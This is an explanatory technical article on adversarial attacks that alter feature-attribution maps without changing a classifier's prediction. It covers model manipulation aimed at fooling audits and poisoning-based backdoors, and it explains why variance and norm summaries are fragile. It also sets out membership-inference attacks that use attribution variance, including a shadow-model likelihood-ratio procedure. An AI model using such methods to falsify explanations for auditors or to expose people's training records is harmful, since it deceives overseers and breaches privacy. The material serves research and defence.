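# Adversarial attacks on feature attributions and on their variance and norms

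## Attribution maps and what it means to attack one

A feature attribution is a set of scores estimating how much each part of an input contributed to a machine-learning model's prediction. The parts are usually pixels for an image classifier, words for a text model, and entries on an application form for a credit model. The scores for one prediction, one per input feature, form an attribution map, which for images is usually drawn as a heat map over the picture. Researchers call these attributions post-hoc because they compute them after training, from a model that was not designed to be readable. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish attribution from interpretability, which is a property of the model itself, and from explanation, a wider category that also includes rules, examples and counterfactuals. Most papers use "explanation" more loosely to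 mean an attribution map, which is where the phrase "attack on an explanation" comes from.

People read these maps to decide whether to trust a prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a doctor whose model predicts flu, with a sneeze and a headache counting for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counting against it. They also describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. Its attributions rested on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic, a problem that the accuracy figure did not show. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, add a lender and a borrower who both want to know why a model classified someone as a credit risk, and a clinician who uses the map to choose where to take a biopsy.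 Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, list regulatory audits, debugging and scientific discovery as uses. All of these readers act on the map, so somebody may gain by falsifying it.

### Logits, probabilities and the gradient

A classifier computes one number for each class. Write $S_c(x)$ for the number that the network gives class $c$ on the input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. This is the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

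$$P_c(x) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{S_j(x)}}$$

An attribution can explain either a class's logit $S_c$ or its probability $P_c$. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) maximises the logit rather than the probability when generating images typical of a class, because an optimiser can raise the probability just by lowering the other classes' scores. The two quantities also have different gradients. The gradient of the probability is $P_c\,(\nabla S_c - \sum_j P_j \nabla S_j)$, which shrinks towards zero as the network becomes certain, even where the gradient of the logit is large. Logit and probability maps of the same prediction can therefore differ enormously in scale.

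The plain gradient, or saliency map, is the simplest attribution:

$$A(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Simonyan and colleagues motivate the gradient map by analogy with a linear model, whose weights show which pixels matter. Near any one image, a deep network is approximately linear, with the gradient as its weights. They take the gradient's absolute values, keep the largest across the colour channels, and get the whole map from a single backward pass.

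The gradient measures local sensitivity, which differs from contribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the difference with a network of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient attribution gives $x$ no credit, even though raising $x$ from 0 to 2 increases the output from 0 to 1.

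One common adjustment is to multiply each gradient by the value of its feature:

$$A_i(x) = x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model without a constant term, $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, this gives $w_i x_i$, exactly what feature $i$ adds to the total. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a pixel with the value 0 always gets a score of 0. If black is 0 and a classifier correctly finds a black ball on a white background, the ball will be missing from its map. Multiplying by the input also doesn't help in the flat example above, because the gradient there is zero and so the product is too.

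### Baselines, completeness and leave-one-out

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with the flat region by adding up gradients along a straight line that starts somewhere else. The starting point is the baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros in place of a word. Their method, integrated gradients, is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

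where $F$ is the output under study. In the one-variable example the line runs from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, and the score comes to $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, the full rise in the output. In practice a programmer replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

The scores of integrated gradients always satisfy

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

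This property, called completeness, means that the map's values add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. The plain gradient does not have it. Completeness constrains only the total. With two features and a difference of 1, the maps $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ and $(10,\ -9)$ are both complete. The total also depends on the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey list several common ones, including all zeros, the average of the data, a random training example and a blurred copy of the image. A different baseline can produce a different map even without an attack.

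Leave-one-out needs no derivatives at all. It blanks one feature at a time and records how far the output falls. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, write it as

$$\phi(x)_i = f(x)_c - f(x_{(i)})_c$$

where $f(x)_c$ is the probability of the predicted class $c$ and $x_{(i)}$ is the input with feature $i$ set to a reference value such as 0. The price is one run of the network per feature, plus one for the original input.

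These definitions can disagree even on a simple function. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$, with zeros as the baseline, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller variable, as Sundararajan and colleagues note, so its map is $(1, 0)$. Leave-one-out gives $(1, 1)$, because blanking either variable brings the output down to 0, and those scores add up to twice the actual rise. Averaging over the two orders in which one can switch the variables on gives $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$. All three maps are valid under their own definitions. On real models, Sarpong and Commey report that across six attribution methods and four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Since methods normally disagree, an attack has to be defined more narrowly, as someone changing the map produced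 by one method that was fixed in advance.

Five other methods turn up constantly in the attack literature.

- SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps: $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} A(x + \varepsilon_k)$, with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon_k$. Smilkov and colleagues liked noise of 10% to 20% of the input's range and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies.
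- Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, takes the gradient of the logit at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. It averages that gradient into one weight per internal feature map and adds the weighted feature maps up, keeping the positive part. The heat map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks that they used.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total to stay the same at every layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output.
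- LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, switches parts of the input off at random, queries the model on the results and fits a small linear model to the answers, with more weight on samples close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution.
- SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, score a feature by how much learning its value changes the expected prediction, averaged over every order in which one could learn the features. The scores add up to the gap between the average prediction and this one.

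Gradient attributions are based on the network's derivatives. They include the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and Grad-CAM is a related method. Leave-one-out, LIME and the general-purpose versions of SHAP use only the model's outputs on altered inputs.

### Moving the map and keeping the prediction

An ordinary adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. An attack on an explanation changes the attribution map but leaves the prediction the same. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes the ordinary attack as pushing an image across a decision boundary, and the attack on an explanation as moving it along the boundary's contour while staying on the same side. Baniecki and Biecek credit the first attack of this kind to Ghorbani and colleagues, who warn that such attacks may be especially hard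 to notice because the predicted label doesn't change.

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) sets three conditions. Let $g$ be the network's output, $h$ the attribution map, and $x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \delta x$ the altered input.

1. The output stays nearly the same: $g(x_{\mathrm{adv}}) \approx g(x)$.
2. The map comes close to a target map $h^t$ that the attacker chose: $h(x_{\mathrm{adv}}) \approx h^t$.
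3. The perturbation $\delta x$ is too small for a person to see.

The perturbation must be small because a different photograph of a dog ought to have a different map, so changing the map with a large perturbation is trivial. If the attack didn't also have to leave the model's output unchanged, an ordinary adversarial example may count, since Yang and colleagues found that these also change the leave-one-out map drastically.

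Attacks differ in how tightly they constrain the model's output. Ghorbani and colleagues look for the perturbation that changes the map most, either in any direction or in a chosen one, while changing no pixel by more than $\epsilon$ and keeping the predicted label the same. Keeping the label is a much weaker constraint than keeping the output fixed, because a two-class model can fall from 95% certainty to 51% without changing its label. If the attribution is complete, the sum of its scores must then change too, so part of the change in the map accurately reflects the change in output. Dombrowski and colleagues hold the entire vector of class probabilities approximately constant. If an attack fixes both the baseline and the specific output that a complete map explains, the sum of the scores cannot change, and the attack can only redistribute them.

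An attacker can alter the input or the model. An input attack suits someone who supplies or handles the data, such as a loan applicant or a person with access to a hospital's image files. The usual method is gradient descent on a loss that penalizes both distance from the desired map and any change in the model's output. This requires the network's weights, because the attacker must differentiate the attribution. Keeping the weights secret gives only partial protection, since Baniecki and Biecek also cite input attacks that work without access to the model.

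Model manipulation suits an attacker who trains or delivers the network, such as a company expecting an audit. The attacker adjusts the weights so that the maps change across a whole dataset while the predictions barely change. This requires control over training or the final weights, but every later user then gets false maps even on unmodified inputs. A backdoor combines model and input manipulation. The attacker plants a weakness in the model, often by poisoning its training data, and triggers it with a particular pattern in the input.

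### How researchers measure a changed map

Several measures quantify how much an attack changes a map. Ghorbani and colleagues use two that depend only on the order of the features. Top-$k$ intersection takes the $k$ highest-scoring features before the attack and counts how many are still in the top $k$ afterwards. Spearman's rank correlation compares the complete ranking of the features, with 1 for an identical order and values near 0 for unrelated ones. The top-$k$ count reflects what a reader looks at, but it can overstate the change in an image's map. If a map of isolated bright pixels shifts sideways by one pixel, the overlap may vanish, though a person would see practically the same picture.

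Dombrowski and colleagues compare the scores themselves, using three measures. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two maps' scores follow a linear relationship. The structural similarity index compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch, so it is closer to what a person would notice. Both equal 1 for identical maps. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between corresponding scores and equals 0 for identical maps. Their attack aims at a target map, so success means high similarity to that map, whereas for Ghorbani and colleagues it means low similarity to the original. Ghorbani and colleagues also perturb every pixel at random by $\pm\epsilon$ to separate the attack's effect from that of random noise of the same size.

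Both teams rescale each map so that its scores add up to one before comparing maps. This is sensible for heat maps, because readers care which regions stand out, not what the units are. But it discards the map's overall size, which many automated uses partly depend on. Someone monitoring thousands of predictions will not inspect every heat map, but will compute one number from each, such as its variance or norm, and set a threshold. Yang and colleagues do much the same when they flag an image as adversarial because its scores are too widely spread. The similarity measures are a poor guide to such a number. Shuffling the scores among the pixels can sharply reduce the top-$k$ overlap without changing the variance, while multiplying every score by ten increases the norm tenfold without changing the ranking. This leaves open what happens to such a number when an attacker changes the map but not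 the prediction.

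## Variance, norms and other one-number summaries of a map

How much an attacker can change a summary depends on what the summary measures. An attribution map $a = (a_1, \dots, a_d)$ has one score for each of $d$ features. Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, use the term scalar summary for a number, such as a variance or a norm, that stands in for the whole map. A colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 3,072 input values, so a scalar summary of its map reduces 3,072 scores to one number. A map with four scores, $(3, 1, 0, 0)$, shows what is lost.

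### Norms and variance

The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the scores. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$\|a\|_1 = \sum_{i=1}^d |a_i|, \qquad \|a\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^d a_i^2}$$

For $(3, 1, 0, 0)$ they are 4 and $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. Both measure how large the scores are overall, and neither depends on their signs. They differ in that squaring gives extra weight to big scores. The maps $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ both have an L1 norm of 4, but their L2 norms are 2 and 4. In general

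$$\|a\|_2 \le \|a\|_1 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|a\|_2$$

The L1 and L2 norms are equal when a single feature has all the score, and the ratio of L1 to L2 is largest when every score has the same size. With 3,072 scores, the L1 norm can be anything from 1 to about 55 times the L2 norm.

The variance measures how far the feature scores in one map lie from their mean $\mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i a_i$. It does not measure how much a feature's score would fluctuate if someone recomputed the map with different random noise.

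Two of the main papers on these summaries define it differently. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, who use it to guess whether an example was in a model's training data, add up the squared deviations and stop there. Huang and colleagues divide the sum by the number of features:

$$V_{\text{sum}}(a) = \sum_{i=1}^d (a_i - \mu)^2, \qquad V(a) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^d (a_i - \mu)^2$$

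The mean of $(3, 1, 0, 0)$ is 1, so the squared deviations are 4, 0, 1 and 1, and the two formulas give 6 and 1.5. Huang and colleagues call theirs the sample variance, a name statisticians usually keep for division by $d - 1$, but the difference is negligible with thousands of pixels. Both formulas rank maps from the same model in the same order, but the choice matters when a threshold is carried from one dataset to another. Shokri and colleagues use shopping records with 600 features and hospital records with 6,170. If the scores in both were equally spread out, the undivided sum would be about ten times larger for the hospital records. From here on, "variance" means the version divided by $d$.

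The variance and the L2 norm look like separate quantities, but one nearly determines the other. Expanding the square gives

$$\sum_i (a_i - \mu)^2 = \sum_i a_i^2 - 2\mu \sum_i a_i + d\mu^2$$

and since $\sum_i a_i = d\mu$, the last two terms combine:

$$V_{\text{sum}}(a) = \|a\|_2^2 - d\mu^2$$

For the four-score map this is $10 - 4 \times 1 = 6$, as before. When positive and negative scores roughly cancel, $\mu$ is small compared with the typical size of a score, and the sum of squared deviations nearly equals the squared L2 norm. A mean that is small only in absolute terms is not enough. If every score is 0.001, the correction $d\mu^2$ equals the whole squared norm and the variance is zero.

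No such identity relates the variance to the L1 norm, but Shokri and colleagues report that using the L1 norm instead of the variance made no difference in their experiments. They explain the high variances by larger absolute scores. We would expect both results if their maps differed mainly in overall size, because multiplying a map by $t$ multiplies its L1 norm by $|t|$ and its variance by $t^2$, so both numbers rank such maps in the same order. The rankings can differ for maps of similar size that are not equally concentrated. For example, $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ both have L1 norm 4, but only the second has nonzero variance.

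Signs need more care than the papers give them. Shokri and colleagues keep the sign of each gradient. Huang and colleagues also study saliency maps, which contain only absolute values, and remark that such maps cannot separate features that count for a prediction from features that count against it. They don't see this as a direct concern for their attacks, since those rely on scalar summaries. For the norms they are exactly right, because a norm discards the signs anyway. For the variance, dropping the signs changes the mean and therefore the answer. The variance of the absolute scores is

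$$V(|a|) = \frac{1}{d}\left(\|a\|_2^2 - \frac{\|a\|_1^2}{d}\right)$$

which can never exceed the variance of the signed scores, because $|\sum_i a_i| \le \|a\|_1$. The gap can be large. If the signed scores follow a normal distribution centred on zero, taking absolute values removes a fraction $2/\pi$ of the variance, about 64%. Two teams that both report "the variance of the gradient" may be reporting numbers that differ by nearly a factor of three for the same network and the same image.

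### Measures of spread that resist outliers

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 1.22 for $(3, 1, 0, 0)$, and is in the same units as the scores. Yang and colleagues, whose detector flags images with widely spread scores, tried it along with two other measures of dispersion, the median absolute deviation (MAD) and the interquartile range (IQR). The MAD is the median distance of the scores from their median. In the example the median is 0.5, the distances are 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the MAD is 0.5. The IQR is the 75th percentile of the scores minus the 25th. By the rule that Yang and colleagues use, these percentiles are 1 and 0, so the IQR is 1. Software that interpolates between neighbouring scores would give 1.5 here, but the difference is negligible on maps with thousands of scores.

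The MAD and the IQR barely respond to extreme scores. Replacing the 3 with 300 raises the variance from 1.5 to about 16,800 but doesn't change the MAD or the IQR. Attackers can make the variance as large as they like by changing the scores of a few pixels, but they would have to change about a quarter of all the scores to do the same to the IQR, and about half for the MAD.

Because of this robustness, both measures can miss changes in sparse maps. Black pixels score 0 under gradient times input, and also under leave-one-out when its reference value is 0, because replacing a black pixel with 0 changes nothing. If more than half of an image is black, the median score and the MAD are both 0, regardless of the other pixels' scores. If more than three quarters is black, the IQR is 0 too. An attacker could then rearrange or inflate every score on the object in the picture without changing either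 measure.

### Measures of concentration

Another family of summaries asks how unequally a map divides its total among the features, whatever that total is. The most common is the Gini index, which economists use for the inequality of incomes. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) applies it to the absolute values of the scores, to test whether training a network on attacked inputs makes its maps sparser. *H-Sets* (2026), a paper on interactions between image features, gives the formula as

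$$G(a) = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^d \frac{|a|_{(k)}}{\|a\|_1} \cdot \frac{d - k + 0.5}{d}$$

where $|a|_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest absolute score. For $(3, 1, 0, 0)$ the sorted shares of the total are 0, 0, ¼ and ¾. The last two have weights 0.375 and 0.125, each product comes to 0.09375, and $G = 1 - 2 \times 0.1875 = 0.625$. A map with equal scores has a Gini index of 0. *H-Sets* puts the other extreme, where one feature has everything, at 1, though the formula actually gives $1 - 1/d$: 0.75 with four features and 0.9997 with 3,072.

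Entropy measures the same thing in the opposite direction. Turn the scores into shares $p_i = |a_i| / \|a\|_1$ and compute

$$H(a) = -\frac{1}{\ln d} \sum_{i=1}^d p_i \ln p_i$$

The result is 1 when every feature has an equal share and 0 when one feature has all of it. For the example it is 0.41. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) applies this formula to a greyscale picture of the map and also computes a histogram entropy, which measures how evenly the pixels are distributed over the 256 grey levels. Although both are called entropy, a completely flat map has the highest possible $H$, because every pixel has an equal share, and the lowest possible histogram entropy, because every pixel has the same grey level.

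A short list of features is easier to read than a long one, but it can contain the wrong features. Researchers still tend to treat concentration as desirable. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025), a study of how pruning a network affects its saliency maps, links a higher Gini index to explanations that are easier for people to understand.

### Four ways to alter one map

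Each row below changes one thing about $(3, 1, 0, 0)$. The Gini index and the entropy use absolute scores.

| Change | Map | L1 | L2 | Variance | Std. dev. | MAD | IQR | Gini | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 3.16 | 1.5 | 1.22 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.41 |
| Order reversed | (0, 0, 1, 3) | 4 | 3.16 | 1.5 | 1.22 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.41 |
| Scores halved | (1.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.58 | 0.375 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.41 |
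| Sign of the 1 flipped | (3, −1, 0, 0) | 4 | 3.16 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.41 |
| 10 added to each score | (13, 11, 10, 10) | 44 | 22.14 | 1.5 | 1.22 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

Reversing the order of the scores points the reader to the wrong features. The original map gives all the credit to the first two features and the reversed map gives it all to the last two, but every number in the row is the same. Each formula either adds up over the features or sorts the scores first, so the result doesn't depend on which score belongs to which feature. Four scores with two zeros among them have 12 possible arrangements, and all 12 share these eight values. Monitoring several summaries at once therefore doesn't help, because a map can be thoroughly misleading while all of them look normal. Only experiments can settle whether an attacker can get a network to produce the rearranged map at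 nearly the same input and with the same prediction.

Halving the scores does the reverse. Heat-map software normally rescales each map before drawing it, so the halved map produces the same picture as the original. But both norms fall by half, and the variance falls to a quarter, from 1.5 to 0.375. Someone monitoring the variance would see an alarming drop, then open the heat map to find out why and see no change. The owner of a network can cause this without touching the input, by rescaling the network's logits.

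Flipping the sign of one entry changes the variance but not the norms. The sum of squares is still 10, but the mean drops from 1 to 0.5, so the identity gives $V_{\text{sum}} = 10 - 4 \times 0.25 = 9$ and a variance of 2.25. If the software draws absolute values, as saliency maps do, the picture is again unchanged, but this time the variance has risen by half.

Adding a constant to a map leaves the variance, the standard deviation, the MAD and the IQR unchanged, but it greatly changes the concentration measures. The Gini index falls from 0.625 to 0.06 and the entropy rises almost to its maximum, because the shares are now nearly equal. Image software does something similar whenever it turns signed scores into shades of grey and represents zero by a middle grey. This probably explains why two results from Myana and colleagues seem to conflict. For Guided IG, a variant of integrated gradients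 that steers its path away from steep gradients, they report a Gini index of 0.80 on the ResNet101 network, which indicates a concentrated map, and an entropy of 0.998, which indicates an almost perfectly even one. They computed the entropy on the greyscale rendering and the Gini index on a different version of the map. Summaries are only comparable if they come from maps that went through the same preprocessing.

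### Location

Myana and colleagues make the general point that concentration measures depend only on the distribution of the scores, not on where in the image the scores lie. Scrambling the pixels of a map turns any structure in it into salt-and-pepper noise but leaves the Gini index and both entropies unchanged. A map focused on the object and a map focused on a few stray pixels can have similar values.

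In a comparison of six attribution methods on six image networks, IDGI, a version of integrated gradients that weights each pixel by its squared gradient, had the highest Gini index on five networks, but its maps matched the objects' outlines worst on all six. On ViT-Base, IDGI had a Gini index of 0.93, and its overlap with the true outline, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, was 0.007. SmoothGrad had the lowest Gini index on that network, 0.65, and an overlap of 0.115.

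The comparison probably exaggerates the failure. To compute the overlap, Myana and colleagues rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, keep the pixels above a threshold, and average the overlap over thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. If a map has a few enormous scores, nearly every other pixel falls below even the lowest threshold, so the retained area is tiny and the overlap is poor even if all of those scores lie on the object. The low figure for IDGI therefore shows that its maps don't cover the objects, but not that their highest scores lie elsewhere, though Myana and colleagues do attribute the spikes to irregular gradients. The argument about scrambling follows from the formulas and doesn't depend on the experiment.

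The concentration measures don't agree with each other either. ERIG, the method that Myana and colleagues propose, produced the most concentrated maps on all six networks by both entropies, but ranked in the middle by the Gini index. They attribute this to IDGI's maps having a few pixels with very high values over a noisy background, while ERIG's maps have no such pixels and little background noise. Anyone who sets an alarm on sparsity therefore has to choose which of these patterns counts as sparse.

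A scalar summary can depend on location if its formula compares neighbouring pixels. Myana and colleagues adapt two such measures from research on image noise. For one, they slide a small filter with the rows $(1, -2, 1)$, $(-2, 4, -2)$ and $(1, -2, 1)$ across the map and average the squared responses. The filter gives zero on a flat patch or a smooth slope and a large value on an isolated spike, so a scrambled map scores as very noisy. Because the measure is sensitive to texture, it would detect an attack that shuffles pixels. It would miss an attack that moves a smooth patch of high scores from the dog to the grass, since the filter gives the same responses wherever the patch is, apart from effects at the edge of the image.

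### What completeness fixes

Integrated gradients and other complete methods come with a constraint that narrows these possibilities. Write $c = F(x) - F(x')$ for the total that their scores must reach. The mean of the map is then $c/d$, and the identity between variance and norm becomes

$$V_{\text{sum}}(a) = \|a\|_2^2 - \frac{c^2}{d}$$

The correction is usually small for images. Suppose the scores sum to $c = 0.9$, with 100 of the 3,072 scores sharing this total equally and the rest zero. The squared L2 norm is 0.0081 and the correction is about 0.00026, or 3% of the squared norm. If an attacker keeps the explained output and the baseline fixed, $c$ is fixed too, so any change in the squared L2 norm changes the sum of squared deviations by the same amount. Monitoring both numbers is then no better than monitoring either one.

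Completeness also puts a floor under the L1 norm. The absolute value of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the absolute values, so

$$\|a\|_1 \ge \Big|\sum_i a_i\Big| = |c|$$

Let $P$ be the sum of the positive scores and $N$ the total absolute value of the negative scores. Then $c = P - N$ and $\|a\|_1 = P + N$. When $c$ is positive, $\|a\|_1 = c + 2N$, so the L1 norm exceeds its minimum, $c$, by $2N$. The L2 norm has a smaller minimum, $|c|/\sqrt{d}$, reached when all $d$ features get the same score. That uniform map has zero variance, so completeness sets no positive lower bound on the variance.

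Completeness sets no upper limit on any of these summaries. For example, moving 100 units of score from the second feature of $(3, 1, 0, 0)$ to the first gives $(103, -99, 0, 0)$. The scores still add up to 4, but the L1 norm is now 202, the L2 norm is about 143, and the variance has risen from 1.5 to about 5,100. Moving 1,000 units would also satisfy completeness. Any upper limit has to come from the network or the attribution method. With integrated gradients, for instance, a feature's score cannot be larger than its distance from the baseline times the steepest slope in that feature's direction along the path.

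IDGI and ERIG have a tighter limit. Both cut the path from the baseline to the input into short steps and divide the change in output at each step among the features, using nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The L1 norm therefore cannot exceed the sum of the output's rises and falls along the path. If the output goes from 0 to 0.6, falls to 0.5 and rises to 0.9, that sum is $0.6 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.1$, and the L1 norm must lie between 0.9 and 1.1. If the output only rises, the L1 norm equals $c$ exactly. An attacker who holds the prediction fixed can then hardly change the L1 norm, and monitoring it adds little to monitoring the change in output. The L2 norm and the variance can still change, because the same total can be spread over many pixels or concentrated on a few.

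The plain gradient's norms have no such lower bound. On the flat stretch of the one-variable network from the previous section, both are 0, while integrated gradients has an L1 norm of 1. The same gap appears when a classifier is almost certain of its answer. Suppose its probability for the predicted class is 0.999 at the image and 0.1 at the baseline. The L1 norm of the probability's gradient can be arbitrarily close to zero, but a complete map of the same probability must have an L1 norm of at least 0.899.

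## Using the summaries to detect training data and adversarial inputs

Classifiers are usually most certain about the examples they learned from, and the gradient of a probability shrinks as the classifier becomes certain. The variance or norm of an attribution map can therefore reveal whether a record was in the training data. Researchers call guessing this membership inference, and a correct guess can itself do harm. As Huang and colleagues point out, anyone who learns that a patient's record went into a model for choosing treatments for one disease also learns that the patient has the disease. Variance and norms can also be used to detect adversarial examples. Anyone who wants to hide that a model trained on some record, or to get an adversarial image past a detector, has a reason to change them.

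In the experiments below, unless noted otherwise, the researchers computed the summary from unmanipulated attribution maps and tested what could be inferred from it. They did not test whether the summary itself could be altered.

### One threshold for every example

Shokri and colleagues propose the simplest attack. The attacker picks a threshold $\tau$ and guesses that an example $x$ with the map $a(x)$ was in the training data if

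$$V_{\text{sum}}(a(x)) \le \tau$$

so a low variance means a member. Training lowers the loss on its examples by making the model more certain of their labels, which pushes the decision boundary away from them. Far from the boundary, a small change to a feature barely affects the output, so all the scores in a gradient map are small and so is their variance. New examples are more likely to lie close to the boundary, where the output is steep.

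A model with two classes shows how strong this effect can be. If $z$ is the difference between the two logits and $P$ is the probability of the first class, the gradient of $P$ is

$$\nabla P = P(1 - P)\,\nabla z$$

The factor $P(1-P)$ is 0.25 on the decision boundary and 0.0099 where the model is 99% certain. If $\nabla z$ is the same in both places, the norms are about 25 times smaller at the second point, and the variance is about 640 times smaller. Logit maps don't have this factor, so the argument is much weaker for them.

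The experiments ran 100 attacks on each of six datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs, Purchase contains shopping records, Texas and Hospital contain hospital records, and Adult contains census records. In every attack, half of the candidates were members of the training set, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Dataset | Features | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Does gradient variance beat guessing? |
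|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 600 | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | No |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | No |
| Hospital | 127 | 64% | 61% | No |
| Adult | at most 104 | 85% | 85% | No |

The gap between a model's training and test accuracy measures how much it has overfitted, or fit its training examples better than new ones. The Hospital and Adult models have almost no gap, so an attacker had little to detect. In a separate test, the attack became more accurate the longer Shokri and colleagues trained the model. But the attack failed on both CIFAR models, even though they overfitted more than the Purchase model. Shokri and colleagues attribute this to the variance of the gradient, which differs so much from one image to the next that it hides the difference between members and non-members.

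The attack's success also depends on the number of features. Shokri and colleagues generated artificial datasets of 20,000 points with between 1 and 10,000 features, trained a small network on half of each, and measured the correlation between membership and the L1 norm of the gradient. There was almost no correlation up to about 100 features. It appeared with thousands of features and weakened as more were added. With few features, the training points fill the space densely, so the network has little freedom in where to put its decision boundary, and members are no further from it than non-members. More features make the data sparse and let the network overfit. With too many, the network can't fit its training data, so its predictions for members aren't especially confident. CIFAR's 3,072 features fall inside the range where the correlation appears for this network, but that range depends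 on the network's size, so the number of features alone doesn't predict whether the attack will work.

Shokri and colleagues trained a neural network to predict membership from the entire map, to test whether the variance attack failed on images because it reduces 3,072 scores to one number. The network did only slightly better than the variance on Purchase and Texas, and still did very poorly on CIFAR-10. Neither attack beat random guessing when the maps came from SmoothGrad. The map added nothing for attackers who knew the model's loss on each example, which requires the true label, so the variance is useful mainly to an attacker who sees only a predicted label and a map.

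### Comparing an example with itself

Huang and colleagues account for the differences between images by working out what variance to expect for each image separately. They build on a likelihood-ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues designed in 2021 for other signals, such as the loss. Their variance version, VAR-LRT, tests one example as follows.

1. The attacker draws a dataset from the same distribution as the real training data.
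2. The attacker trains one shadow model, an imitation of the target, on this dataset with the example included, and a second with the example left out.
3. The attacker computes the example's map under both shadow models and records the two variances.
4. After many repetitions with fresh datasets, the attacker has a list of "in" variances and a list of "out" variances, and fits a normal distribution to each.
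5. The attacker gets the real model's map for the example, computes its variance $v$, and compares how likely $v$ is under the two distributions:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(v;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(v;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

A ratio above a chosen threshold means a member. L1-LRT and L2-LRT follow the same steps with a norm in place of the variance.

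Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plain image has a mean variance of 2 when it is in the training data (standard deviation 0.5) and 4 when it isn't (standard deviation 1). For a busy image, the means are 20 when it is in the training data (standard deviation 2) and 30 when it isn't (standard deviation 3). If the real model gives the plain image a variance of 2.5, the ratio is about 3.7, which mildly favours membership. If it gives the busy image a variance of 21, the ratio is about 119, which is strong evidence of membership. A single threshold doesn't work for both images, because $\tau$ would have to be at least 21 to classify the busy image as a member, and the plain image would then count as a member whether or not the model had trained on it.

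Accuracy over all examples is a poor way to compare such attacks, because an attacker who is certain about a few people does more damage than one who is slightly better than chance about everybody. Huang and colleagues therefore report the true positive rate, the share of members that the attacker identifies, at a fixed low false positive rate, the share of non-members wrongly called members. Random guessing makes the two rates equal. They also report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random member looks more like a member than a random non-member does, with 0.5 for guessing. They attacked vision transformers, a type of image network, which other researchers had already trained on a large general collection and which Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned on smaller datasets. These are their results for CIFAR-10 with gradient times input:

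| Attack | True positives at 0.1% false positives | True positives at 1% false positives | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold on the variance | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.559 |
| VAR-LRT | 2.5% | 12.0% | 0.613 |
| L2-LRT | 7.8% | 14.6% | 0.633 |
| L1-LRT | 9.3% | 15.6% | 0.639 |
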